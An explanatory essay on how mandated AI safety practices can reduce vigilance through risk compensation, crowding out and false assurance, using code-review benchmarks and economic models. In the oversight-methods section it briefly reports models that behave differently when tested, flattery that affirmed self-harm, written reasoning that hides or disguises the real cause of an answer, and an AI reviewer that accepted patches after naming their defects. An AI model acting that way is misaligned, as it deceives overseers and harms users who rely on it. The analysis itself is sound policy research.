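# Risk compensation and false assurance from mandated minimum safety practices

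## Required safety practices and the ways they can make people less careful

Governments require safety practices in many fields, such as seat belts in cars, inspections of aircraft, and calculations of whether a bank would survive a recession. These rules change people's habits as well as their equipment. A driver with a seat belt may drive faster, and a company that has passed a compulsory inspection may stop looking for faults the inspection doesn't cover. Economists, psychologists and road-safety researchers have studied these responses for about half a century. They disagree mostly about how much of a safety rule's benefit disappears because people take less care.

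The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. A law might require every AI developer to have a second AI model review what its systems produce before anyone relies on it. Such reviewers already exist for systems that write software. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people eventually found. The models were not told that a bug was there. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. On one large company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-5.2, and the strongest reviewers found only about a third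 of the known defects. Reviewers also sometimes accept code after finding a defect in it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one version of Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 faulty patches, including 16 in which it had named the defect.

The developer's engineers know that a reviewer has checked the code, so they skim it. Customers see that the product complies with the law and skip their own trial. The responsible agency sends its inspectors elsewhere because it has a certificate on file. The reviewer has missed between a quarter and two thirds of the faults, and fewer people are now looking for them.

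The case is invented. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California requires no AI developer to undergo an audit and no model to meet a substantive standard before release, though the governor has asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification.

### Mandated minimums and vigilance

A mandated minimum is a safety practice that a law or regulator requires of everyone it covers, without requiring anything more. It makes the firms that were doing the least do more, but it also lets any firm that meets it say that it has done enough.

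Governments set minimum safety practices because markets often supply too little safety. A firm rarely bears the whole cost of its accidents, and its customers cannot see how much care went into the product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, reports that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone did not prevent them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a company's own directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may not know whether it follows its published safety framework, which explains how it will keep risks acceptable.

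Vigilance is the care people take voluntarily, such as checking, testing, doubting and reporting. It is similar to what economists of accident law call the care level, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates from the activity level. For a driver, the care level is how cautiously they drive each mile, and the activity level is how many miles they drive. A company that trusts a compulsory review may check each AI output less closely, and it may also use AI where it used to hesitate. Either response raises the risk, so measuring only the first would underestimate the increase.

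The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman began much of the modern debate with his 1975 study of American car-safety rules. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he gives a general reason why a rule might make people less vigilant. A rule stops people from doing what they would otherwise choose, but it "doesn't take the basic incentive away". Drivers still want to arrive early, and developers still want to release before their competitors.

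### Risk compensation, crowding out and false assurance

Three different responses go by similar names, and writers often confuse them.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. Face masks are one example. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from smart devices to compare American states and counties before and after they ordered people to wear masks. Under the orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. The data were not sufficient to determine whether infections rose or fell on balance.

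Risk homeostasis, a much stronger idea, is often called risk compensation too. It holds that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to restore it whenever it changes, so they would tend to offset any safety they thought they had gained. Risk compensation requires only that one protective behaviour leads to another, riskier one, and the effect can be small. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes the two ideas and finds that compensation was partial at best.

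Crowding out means people do less safety work themselves because someone else now does some. For example, a tenant who used to test the smoke alarm now and then stops once the landlord is required to test it every year, because there seems little point in doing the job twice. The tenant takes no new risks with candles and may feel no safer than before.

False assurance occurs when a passed check leads someone to believe that a thing is safer than it is. For example, someone buying a used car sees a valid roadworthiness certificate and decides not to pay a mechanic to look over the car. The inspector properly examined the brakes, lights and tyres but did not open the gearbox, which fails a month later.

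In practice, the responses overlap. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* considers a search engine that screens its users' queries for signs of disease. Users might rely on the search engine to watch for illness and put off seeing a doctor even when they think they should, which is crowding out. Yet only around 16% of users in one study had searched for their symptoms before diagnosis, and a screening model can do little for people who never type the relevant words. Those users would be relying on protection they did not have. The terms for these responses also get confused. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, a systematic review, describes the early worry about masks as a "false sense of security" and calls it risk compensation. But a mask wearer who goes to a restaurant may know accurately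 how much protection the mask gives and choose to go anyway.

That last point matters for judging a rule. Risk compensation can be a reasonable response to real safety, because the person trades some of the new protection for something else, such as time, money or company. It can still be unfair if the extra risk falls on somebody else, as when a belted driver speeds past pedestrians. Crowding out can also be reasonable, so long as the other party does the work well. False assurance, however, rests on a mistake, and people who relax because of it run a risk they would have refused had they known about it.

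The mistake also has no fixed relation to how good the check is. Drivers who understand seat belts will not take much extra risk because they are wearing a bad one, but someone who knows only that a product "passed" may relax as much after a useless check as after an excellent one.

Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review of whether an AI company complies with its own safety framework could create a false sense of security. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company can fully comply with a poor framework. One remedy is to state the degree of confidence in every result, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes assurance levels for that purpose.

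### Whose vigilance is at stake

Developers have the most voluntary precautions they could drop. They can run tests that no law requires, delay a release because one engineer is uneasy, or pay outsiders to attack a model. Once a minimum is mandated, a manager can question the expense of any of these by arguing that the company already complies.

Users, from hospitals to individual programmers, would no longer read outputs closely, check them against another source or keep a manual fallback. The public, including journalists, voters and people affected by the decisions of AI systems they never use, would stop asking how products work, reporting odd results and pressing for stronger rules.

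Required safety practices can also make regulators less careful. An agency with a certificate on file may inspect less and put off revising the rule. The temptation is stronger under delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a company or private body certify compliance on its behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with much of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

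These losses can reinforce one another. Developers learn about faults from users' complaints, and regulators from the press, so when users stop looking for faults, developers and regulators hear about fewer of them and have less reason to look themselves.

### The main AI oversight methods

An AI oversight method is a way to check whether an AI system behaves as intended. The simplest is human review, in which a person reads the system's output or approves an action before the system carries it out. Human review is slow, and AI agents now write code faster than people can review it, which is why people want AI reviewers.

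Before release, developers and outside evaluators also test a model by giving it standard sets of tasks, deliberately trying to make it misbehave (red-teaming), and measuring whether it could help with, say, a cyberattack. Casper and colleagues describe the limits of these tests, which establish only a lower bound on the model's worst possible behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly missed a strong tendency to flatter in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently. The evaluation group Apollo Research saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's.

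Using one model to check another is cheaper than human review and runs at the speed of the system under review. It works better if the two models miss different errors, and to some extent they do. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. A single AI review found between 20% and 40% of them on average. The best pairing was a fresh session of the model that had written the material and a model from another company. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh sessions of the original model. The experiment is small, and Song reports gaps in its records, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Another problem with using one model to check another is that nobody has verified the checking model's own aims.

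The last method is to read a model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or a monitoring program can search those steps for signs of trouble. But the steps do not always show how the model reached its answer. In some experiments, models picked an answer because of a hint they should have ignored, such as the correct option always being "B", and then presented a logical argument for it. Training that rewards or penalizes the written reasoning can make this worse, because models may learn to disguise their reasoning.

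All four methods are immature, in the sense that the share of faults they miss is either high or unknown. Code review has a high miss rate in many settings, but researchers can estimate it by counting the bugs that come to light later. There is no such list of dangerous capabilities to count against, and Casper and colleagues say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Miss rates can also fall faster than many legislatures can pass a bill. The leading AI code reviewers missed about half of the known bugs in February 2026 and a little over a quarter in July.

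### Offset and backfire

There is a strong case that an imperfect requirement may still be better than none, so these problems don't show that a government should wait for better methods. Police have long used fingerprints although criminals can wear gloves, and Casper and colleagues use this comparison to defend techniques for tracing AI-generated content that are just as easy to evade. Pereira and colleagues found that their best reviewers missed two thirds of the defects, but they still recommend using them to help human reviewers, though not as a check that code must pass. Peltzman has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt, and Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some loss of care after the American car-safety rules, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it.

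*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a weak rule that binds only the firms adapting an AI system makes things worse. In the same model, stronger rules that also bind the original developer can leave everyone they bind better off.

To compare such claims one needs a common measure. The offset is the share of a measure's expected benefit that is lost because behaviour changes, where the expected benefit is what the measure would achieve if everyone stayed exactly as careful as before:

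offset = (expected benefit − actual benefit) ÷ expected benefit

At 0%, nobody has become less careful, or their doing so did no harm. At 100%, the benefit is gone. Above 100%, the measure backfires and leaves people less safe than they were without it.

In the sample from Yang and colleagues, human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the change went in, and people noticed the other half only afterwards. Human review alone therefore catches 50 bugs in every 100. Claude Opus 5 finds 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers missed, which adds 32.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 finds 36.4%, which adds 18.2. Suppose a law now requires AI review, and the human reviewers stop reviewing altogether in response.

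| Bugs caught per 100 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review only, before the law | 50 | 50 |
| Both, with people as careful as before | 68.2 | 82.1 |
| AI review only, after people give up | 47.7 | 71.9 |
| Expected benefit of the law | 18.2 | 32.1 |
| Actual benefit | −2.3 | 21.9 |
| Offset | 113% | 32% |

With the newer model the law survives even a total collapse of human vigilance, at the price of about a third of its benefit. With the older one it backfires. (The 50 is partly an artefact, since Yang and colleagues built the sample half and half, and bugs that nobody ever noticed are missing from it.)

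People seldom stop looking for bugs altogether, but the weaker the required method is, the less they have to relax for the law to do harm. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, they would have to miss nearly nine in ten of the bugs they used to catch before the law did harm. With a reviewer that finds a third of all bugs, roughly the rate that Pereira and colleagues measured, they would have to miss only half. Both figures assume that the bugs people still catch are a random selection of those they used to catch.

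Both calculations depend on how many faults the method misses. If nobody knows a test's miss rate, its expected benefit is also unknown, and a regulator who saw vigilance fall could not tell whether the rule was still worth having.

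## Theory: how much caution one person or company gives up

Suppose an AI developer's systems contain 1,000 faults a year. The developer's engineers catch 60% of them, so 400 reach customers. A law then requires an oversight method that catches 30% of the faults the engineers miss. If the engineers stay as careful as before, the method catches 120 of the 400, and 280 reach customers.

But the engineers know about the method and become less careful. If they now catch 50% of the faults, 500 get past them, the method stops 150 of those, and 350 reach customers. The law has reduced the number of faults reaching customers by 50 instead of 120, an offset of 58%. If the engineers catch only 40%, 420 faults reach customers, which is 20 more than before the law.

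The break-even point lies in between. If the engineers catch a share c of the faults, the share that reaches customers is (1 − c) × 0.7, and the law stops being useful when that equals the original 0.4:

c = 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 43%

So the share of faults the engineers catch themselves can fall from 60% to 43% before customers are worse off. With a method that catches only 5% of what they miss, the limit is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or 58%. The benefit is then gone once the engineers miss 21 of the 600 faults they used to catch, a change few companies would notice.

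The break-even point also depends on how careful the developer was to begin with.

| Share the engineers caught before the law | Faults that got through | Break-even share, method catches 30% | Break-even share, method catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 86% | 89% |
| 60% | 400 | 43% | 58% |
| 20% | 800 | none | 16% |

At the careless developer in the bottom row, the better method cuts the faults that get through from 800 to 700 even if the engineers stop looking altogether. The careful developer in the top row can relax its own checking only very slightly before more faults get through than before. A mandated minimum therefore does most good at the firms that were doing least and is most likely to do harm at the firms that were already doing well.

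The rule's benefit depends on how well the method works, but people decide how much care to give up based on how well they believe it works. If the share of faults that engineers catch themselves falls to 50% with either method, the better method leaves 350 faults and the weaker one leaves 475. A regulator can therefore limit the damage from a weak method, without improving it, by making sure everyone knows how little it catches.

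All of this assumes that the method catches the same share of the engineers' misses, whichever faults they miss. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the familiar picture of safety measures as slices of Swiss cheese. The protection depends partly on whether the holes in one slice are independent of the holes in the next, and often they aren't. In code-review tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had let through than on the others, so to some extent it struggled with the same bugs as people.

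In the extreme case, the method catches 300 of the 1,000 faults, all among the 600 that the engineers already catch. If the engineers stay careful, the law has no effect and 400 faults still get through. If they relax to 50%, the result depends on which 100 faults they stop catching. If the method catches all of those, customers are no worse off and the engineers save some work. If it catches none, 500 get through. If the 100 are a random selection of what the engineers used to catch, the method stops half of them and 450 get through. Such a method adds no protection when engineers stay careful, but it can replace part of their work if they know which faults it catches.

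### A model of one AI lab

The arithmetic starts from a given fall in care. Predicting the size of that fall requires specifying what the developer wants. The economist Philip Trammell does this for a single AI lab, in a model that leaves out the lab's own safety work. This isolates risk compensation, because the lab can respond to outside help only by deploying something more dangerous, not by testing less.

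In the model, other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The lab then chooses C, which measures how capable and widely deployed its system is. The system either turns out to be safe or causes a catastrophe that humanity does not survive. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), so survival is certain at C = 0 and becomes less likely as C grows, but more slowly when there has been more safety work. The lab's payoff is C + k if the system is safe and zero in a catastrophe. The constant k is how much the lab thinks a world without the new AI is worth, compared with the catastrophe. For most people it would be positive.

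The lab chooses capability C to maximize its expected payoff, (C + k) × exp(−C/S). Raising C increases the payoff from survival, C + k, at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of survival, exp(−C/S), at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab therefore chooses C = S − k, where the two rates are equal, and its chance of survival is exp(−1 + k/S).

If k is positive, this probability falls as S rises. In the table, k = 1, and the last two columns also cap the lab's capability at C = 3.

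| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen | Survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

At S = 1, the technology is so dangerous that the lab deploys nothing, and everyone survives. Doubling S from 2 to 4 would raise survival from 61% to 78% if the lab left its system unchanged. But the lab triples the system's capability and survival falls to 47%, so the lab's response offsets 178% of the potential gain.

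The lab's choice makes sense on its own terms, since by its own estimate its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. In effect, safety work reduces the risk of adding capability, so the lab adds more. Trammell compares this to a government that wants people to eat more carrots and pays for better carrot farming. Shoppers may spend some of what they save on potatoes, much as the lab responds to safety work by pursuing more capability. People outside the lab who share the danger and get little of the benefit have no reason to welcome this.

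The sign of k determines whether more safety work by others raises or lowers the chance of survival. At k = 0, the lab offsets exactly 100% of that work by taking more risk, so survival stays at 37%. A lab with a negative k thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, so it takes terrible risks from the start, and more safety work raises the chance of survival.

Once a lab reaches the limit on capability, it can't use extra safety work to gain more capability, so all of that work improves its chance of survival. The last two columns show this from S = 4 onwards. Aviation seems to have followed this path. Trammell points out that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. People started flying when aircraft became somewhat safer. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer,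 because passengers gain very little from reckless flying. A racing driver gains a lot from going slightly faster, which Trammell thinks explains much of why risk compensation looks larger in motor racing than in ordinary driving.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar point without the mathematics. People can adjust their use of an AI system to how safe it is, so the main worry is a system that behaves well enough for people to want to use it. A system that constantly misbehaves is less of a worry because it is of no use to anyone. A mandated oversight method that makes such a system attractive to use could therefore raise the risk, even if the method does everything its designers promised.

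It is hard to judge how far an actual lab is from its limit. When Trammell wrote, he thought AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous and safety concerns held labs back only slightly, so there was little caution to give up. He expected compensation to matter more once systems offered enormous gains at a serious risk. In the model, a legal cap on what a lab may deploy would have the same effect as a technical limit, so combining a safety requirement with such a cap would leave the lab less room to compensate.

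#### When the lab is wrong about the risk

Trammell also considers a lab that always believes others have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1 and no limit, survival is 37% at S = 1, 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4. The lab does far worse than a well-informed one at every level of S, but in both cases survival falls as safety work increases. He finds that, in general, a mistake about risk can enlarge the compensation, shrink it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on whether the lab overestimates the improvement, not only on whether it overestimates overall safety.

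The important case for false assurance is an improvement that exists only on paper. Suppose S stays at 2, but a worthless certificate convinces the lab that it has risen to 4. The lab raises C from 1 to 3, and survival drops from 61% to 22%. If S had really risen to 4, survival would have dropped only to 47%. A lab with S at 8 is already deploying all the capability it has, so a false report that S was 16 would not change what it does.

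Some of the model's results are extreme because it is so simple. Trammell shows that the same results follow from any survival formula in which safety work only lowers the risk that comes with each unit of capability. Real safety work might instead make modest systems much safer and the most powerful ones hardly safer at all, which would give the lab less reason to increase capability. He also expects people to take a while to respond, and until they do, nothing offsets the safety improvement. He guesses that compensation is usually partial. The model also includes only one lab, and a weak rule can backfire for other reasons when several firms share the revenue from an AI system, as in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

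### Wilde's fixed target

The lab with k = 0 ends up with the same risk whatever anyone does to protect it. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that whole populations behave like this, and that their accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk they are willing to accept.

*Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares the process to a thermostat. A slow boiler or an insensitive thermometer makes the temperature in a house swing up and down, but the average stays at the dial setting. In the same way, people who misjudge a risk are too careful or too careless for a while, until they adjust to the accident rate. If someone invented a cigarette that was half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many, fewer would quit and more people would start, so deaths from smoking would rise.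 People would then cut back on other unhealthy habits, and total deaths due to lifestyle would stay about the same.

Wilde thought people's target level of risk could change, although his theory is often summarized as if the target were fixed. The target depends on what people expect to gain and lose by being careful, and he wanted governments to change those expectations instead of making people's surroundings safer. The ILO Encyclopaedia recommends rewarding workers for accident-free performance, but notes that such rewards also lead people to stop reporting minor accidents.

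A developer that behaves as Wilde's theory describes accepts a fixed level of risk, say 400 faults a year. When the law requires a method that catches 30% of the faults its engineers miss, the developer lets its engineers' own catch rate fall to 43%, and 400 faults still get through. If the method catches only 5% but the developer believes it catches 30%, the developer makes the same adjustment and 543 faults get through. According to the theory, this cannot last, because customers complain, the developer learns that its products have become worse, and its engineers go back to catching more faults. A lasting gap between the risk people want and the risk they run can arise only if they keep misjudging the risk, which can easily happen where faults stay hidden. People soon notice a bug that crashes a program, but not a dangerous capability that nobody has yet tried to use.

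Wilde's best-known evidence comes from Sweden and Iceland, which switched from driving on the left to the right. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend as drivers found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but it doesn't show that they have a target level of risk. Drivers who had never thought about their preferred level of risk would also be nervous in the first weeks and calmer later.

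Nobody seriously disputes that some compensation occurs. If a government banned seat belts and fitted every steering wheel with a spike pointing at the driver's chest, people would drive more slowly. Critics reject the claim that compensation must always be complete. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) gives the actual gain in safety as (1 + f) times the expected gain, so f is the negative of the offset. Wilde's theory requires f to be −1 in the long run, but the chapter reports road measures with values near 0, between 0 and −1, and below −1.

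The mechanism is also a problem, because people can't respond to protection they don't know about, such as the steel beams that manufacturers build into car doors. Wilde would answer that they eventually notice the lower accident rate. But a driver sees very few fatal accidents, and Science Serving Society argues that news reports or national statistics are unlikely to change behaviour by more than a microscopic amount in the short term. Drivers also differ in how they respond. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found a link in Israeli police records between safety systems and speeding, but only among drivers who also had parking tickets.

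The theory is also hard to refute, because nobody can observe the target directly. Deaths per kilometre driven fell enormously during the twentieth century, but the ILO Encyclopaedia argues that deaths per head of population showed no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when the target was lower. The theory can explain stable accident rates by a stable target and falling rates by a falling one, so testing it requires a separate measure of the target. Experiments haven't settled the matter either. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, put people in a simulator and reported support for Wilde because the participants overcompensated on certain driving behaviours. But one would also expect overcompensation on a few behaviours from Trammell's lab, which has no target.

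Researchers still borrow the theory. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) proposes that safety interventions in language models are subject to the same process. Its main example is Peltzman's work on car safety, which it describes as showing a partial offset. That example counts against Wilde's theory, in which the offset is complete. The economic account is more useful here because it allows any offset from nothing to well over 100% and explains what the size depends on. Complete compensation is one special case, and there is no particular reason to expect it from a real company.

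### The doomed climber

If a safety measure only postpones a disaster, it might be better not to have it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", start from a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will get her higher, but it won't get her to the top. At four feet she would break a few bones, and from further up she would die, so a friend should refuse. They then make the same argument about AI, in four premises:

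1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. AI will, on average, be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they don't.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

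It follows that people should not provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

#### Is failure certain?

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI is sure to fail and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, it either never fails or fails later, when it is more powerful, and kills 100,000. The measure is worth having if it brings the chance of failure below 10%. If the later failure would kill only 20,000, a chance below 50% is enough. In general, the chance of failure has to shrink by a larger factor than the harm grows. The premise sets that chance at 100% with or without the measure, so it rules out the main purpose of safety measures, which is to make failure less likely.

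Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that AI will ever be perfectly safe. Every safety measure relies on fallible people and devices, so its reliability is limited. Each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. And even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will exceed safety sooner or later. These reasons don't show that a disaster will happen this century, or that a given measure can't make one ten times less likely in that time.

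The argument also requires the damage to keep growing for as long as the failure is postponed. A climber who is already high enough to die from a fall loses nothing by going higher. The philosophers accept in a footnote that, if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is capable enough that a failure might be fatal. After that point, postponing the failure is simply a gain. The limit on capability in Trammell's model works in much the same way.

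#### Does a later failure make the world worse?

Premise 2 is only about the first failure, which can be misleading, as Cappelen and colleagues themselves show with an example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it should obviously be saved. They reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters would happen anyway, and that a small early one might help to prevent them.

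That may be so, but then the argument depends on the early disaster having this effect. The climber who falls from four feet goes home, or at least starts again from the ground, whereas AI developers keep their models, their chips and most of what they know after an accident. Unless the accident makes them stop, refusing the safety measure leads to the small disaster without preventing the large one later.

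The philosophers also concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell, so she might do better with them despite the greater height. Similarly, an oversight program that monitors an AI system and can cut off its access might encourage people to use more powerful systems, but it could also end an accident early.

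#### Do safety measures make AI more powerful?

Risk compensation enters the argument through premise 3, which is true of some safety measures and false of others. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilised surgical instruments and aircraft maintenance checklists, because these don't obviously make the thing they protect more dangerous over time. A method that persuades a company to release a system it would otherwise have kept back is much more like the climber's chalk. In an online discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the climber example is a very poor fit for the best-known proposal from people who fear a catastrophe, which is to pause or halt development. A pause is also a safety measure, but it makes AI less powerful at any given date. Cappelen and colleagues would probably not object, since they list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument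 might support.

#### Is it right to let a failure happen?

Accepting premise 4 here would mean letting people die in an accident that someone could have prevented, in the hope of avoiding a worse one. In a related proposal, Cappelen and colleagues suggest in *AI Survival Stories* that those who hope for a ban on more powerful AI should use accidents to win support for it, which implies that preventing small accidents could remove the warnings that would bring the ban about. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary.

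They also doubt that withholding the safety measure would work. Companies that profit from AI could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. There may be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to. In that case, the people who withheld the measure would have given up its protection for no benefit.

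## Theory: how a rule for one party changes the effort of others

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. One builds a general model, and another adapts it to a particular job, such as answering patients' questions. A law can bind either company or both. A company that the law doesn't bind may still change its behavior because it knows what the other must now do.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* presents this as a game between a maker and an adapter. They first agree how to share the revenue. The maker then chooses the model's safety level, which the adapter can raise but not lower. Each pays for its own safety work, and doing twice as much costs four times as much. Customers pay more for a safer product. Before the game starts, a regulator may announce a floor, a minimum safety level for the maker's model, the adapter's finished product or both.

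In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, the companies share it equally, and adding an amount x of safety costs x². The adapter gets half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue it received. The maker faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The product's safety is 0.50, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

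### A floor for the adapter alone

Suppose the law now requires finished products to reach 0.49, just below the 0.50 the companies already achieve. The maker knows that the adapter must reach 0.49 whatever model it receives. If the maker does no safety work, the adapter has to do all of it, at a cost of 0.49² = 0.240 against revenue of 0.245. The adapter still makes a small profit, so it goes ahead. The maker collects 0.245 for no safety work, more than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule, and safety falls to 0.49.

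That loss is tiny, but a lower floor can reduce safety more. With a floor F below 0.50, a maker that does no safety work earns F ÷ 2, which is more than 0.1875 whenever F is above 0.375. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore lowers safety to the floor, and one just above 0.375 cuts it by almost a quarter. With a floor below 0.375, the maker would lose more revenue than it saved by stopping safety work, so it doesn't change its effort. The offset can't be calculated for any floor below 0.50, because such a floor would add no safety even if the maker's effort stayed the same.

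The range of floors that backfire widens as the maker keeps more of the revenue. At a fixed share of 20%, only floors above 0.45 backfire, but at 80% the range starts at about 0.30. The paper proves that, for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some floor just below the unregulated level of safety will backfire. In its own worked example, the companies choose their shares after learning of the rule, to maximize their joint profit. The maker then takes 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, the adapter makes no profit, and safety still ends at 0.49. The effect also appears in a more complicated version of the model, in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

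The maker in this game does less because it knows that somebody else will do the work. Its lower effort is crowding out, not the result of a mistake. In the single-lab model, by contrast, the lab used other people's safety work to take more risk.

### Floors for both companies

The paper's other main result is that regulating both companies can increase both safety and profits. If the law requires the maker to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the adapter to reach 1, each adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives revenue of 0.5. Safety doubles, and both companies make more money than they did without a rule.

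| Floor for maker | Floor for adapter | Maker's safety work | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| none | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| none | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

They could have agreed to do this without a law, but neither could have trusted the other. Once the maker had added its 0.5, the adapter would earn 0.25 if it kept its promise and 0.31 if it broke it by adding only 0.25. The maker would then be left with 0.13, less than it would have earned without the agreement. It expects this, so it doesn't agree. A legal floor on both companies makes the promise binding, which may be one reason firms sometimes ask for regulation.

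A floor of 1 for the adapter alone produces the same safety. The maker then works only enough to keep the adapter from giving up, and takes all the profit. In this model, a strict floor for one company is enough to make the product safe, and the floor for the other mostly determines who bears the cost.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a similar problem among competing AI developers. An accident at one careless company could ruin public trust in all of them, so each is tempted to save money on safety and let its competitors bear most of the loss. Compulsory insurance might therefore raise the industry's profits as well as its safety, if it prevented an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

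### Competition and the timing of the deal

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several adapters competing for customers and finds that, in this model, a safety floor never lowers total safety, whichever side it binds. Tsoy attributes the difference from the other model's result to competition and bargaining over fees, which the other model doesn't represent directly.

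The timing of the bargain probably matters most. In the game above, the companies fix their shares before the maker does any safety work, so the maker gains nothing by saving the adapter some expense. In Tsoy's version, the maker does its safety work first and negotiates its fee afterwards. An adapter that has to reach a floor will pay more for a model that is already close to it, so the maker has a reason to do more. Selling access to a finished model seems closer to Tsoy's version, while signing a revenue-sharing deal before development starts seems closer to the game above.

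In Tsoy's model, a safety floor for the maker can leave the product no safer, because the adapter does less. Each adapter wants a certain total level of safety, beyond which more work would cost it more than the accidents it prevented. Suppose that level is 10. If the maker supplies 4, the adapter adds 6. If a law forces the maker to supply 7, the adapter adds only 3, and the product is exactly as safe as before. The adapter fully offsets the maker's extra work until the floor passes 10. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies to everyday failures such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice.

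Neither model includes rival makers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who race to build a powerful system and divide their computing power between safety and performance. It examines subsidies for computing power, not safety floors. If safety gets much harder as systems become more capable, a small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely, because the developer's performance grows faster than its safety. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely, because the developer can then win without neglecting safety. As with the floor for the adapter, a policy aimed at one competitor can help or harm depending on its size.

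### When the required test is unreliable

The game between the maker and the adapter assumes that everyone can see exactly how safe a product is and that violators are always penalized, but neither assumption holds for an immature AI oversight method.

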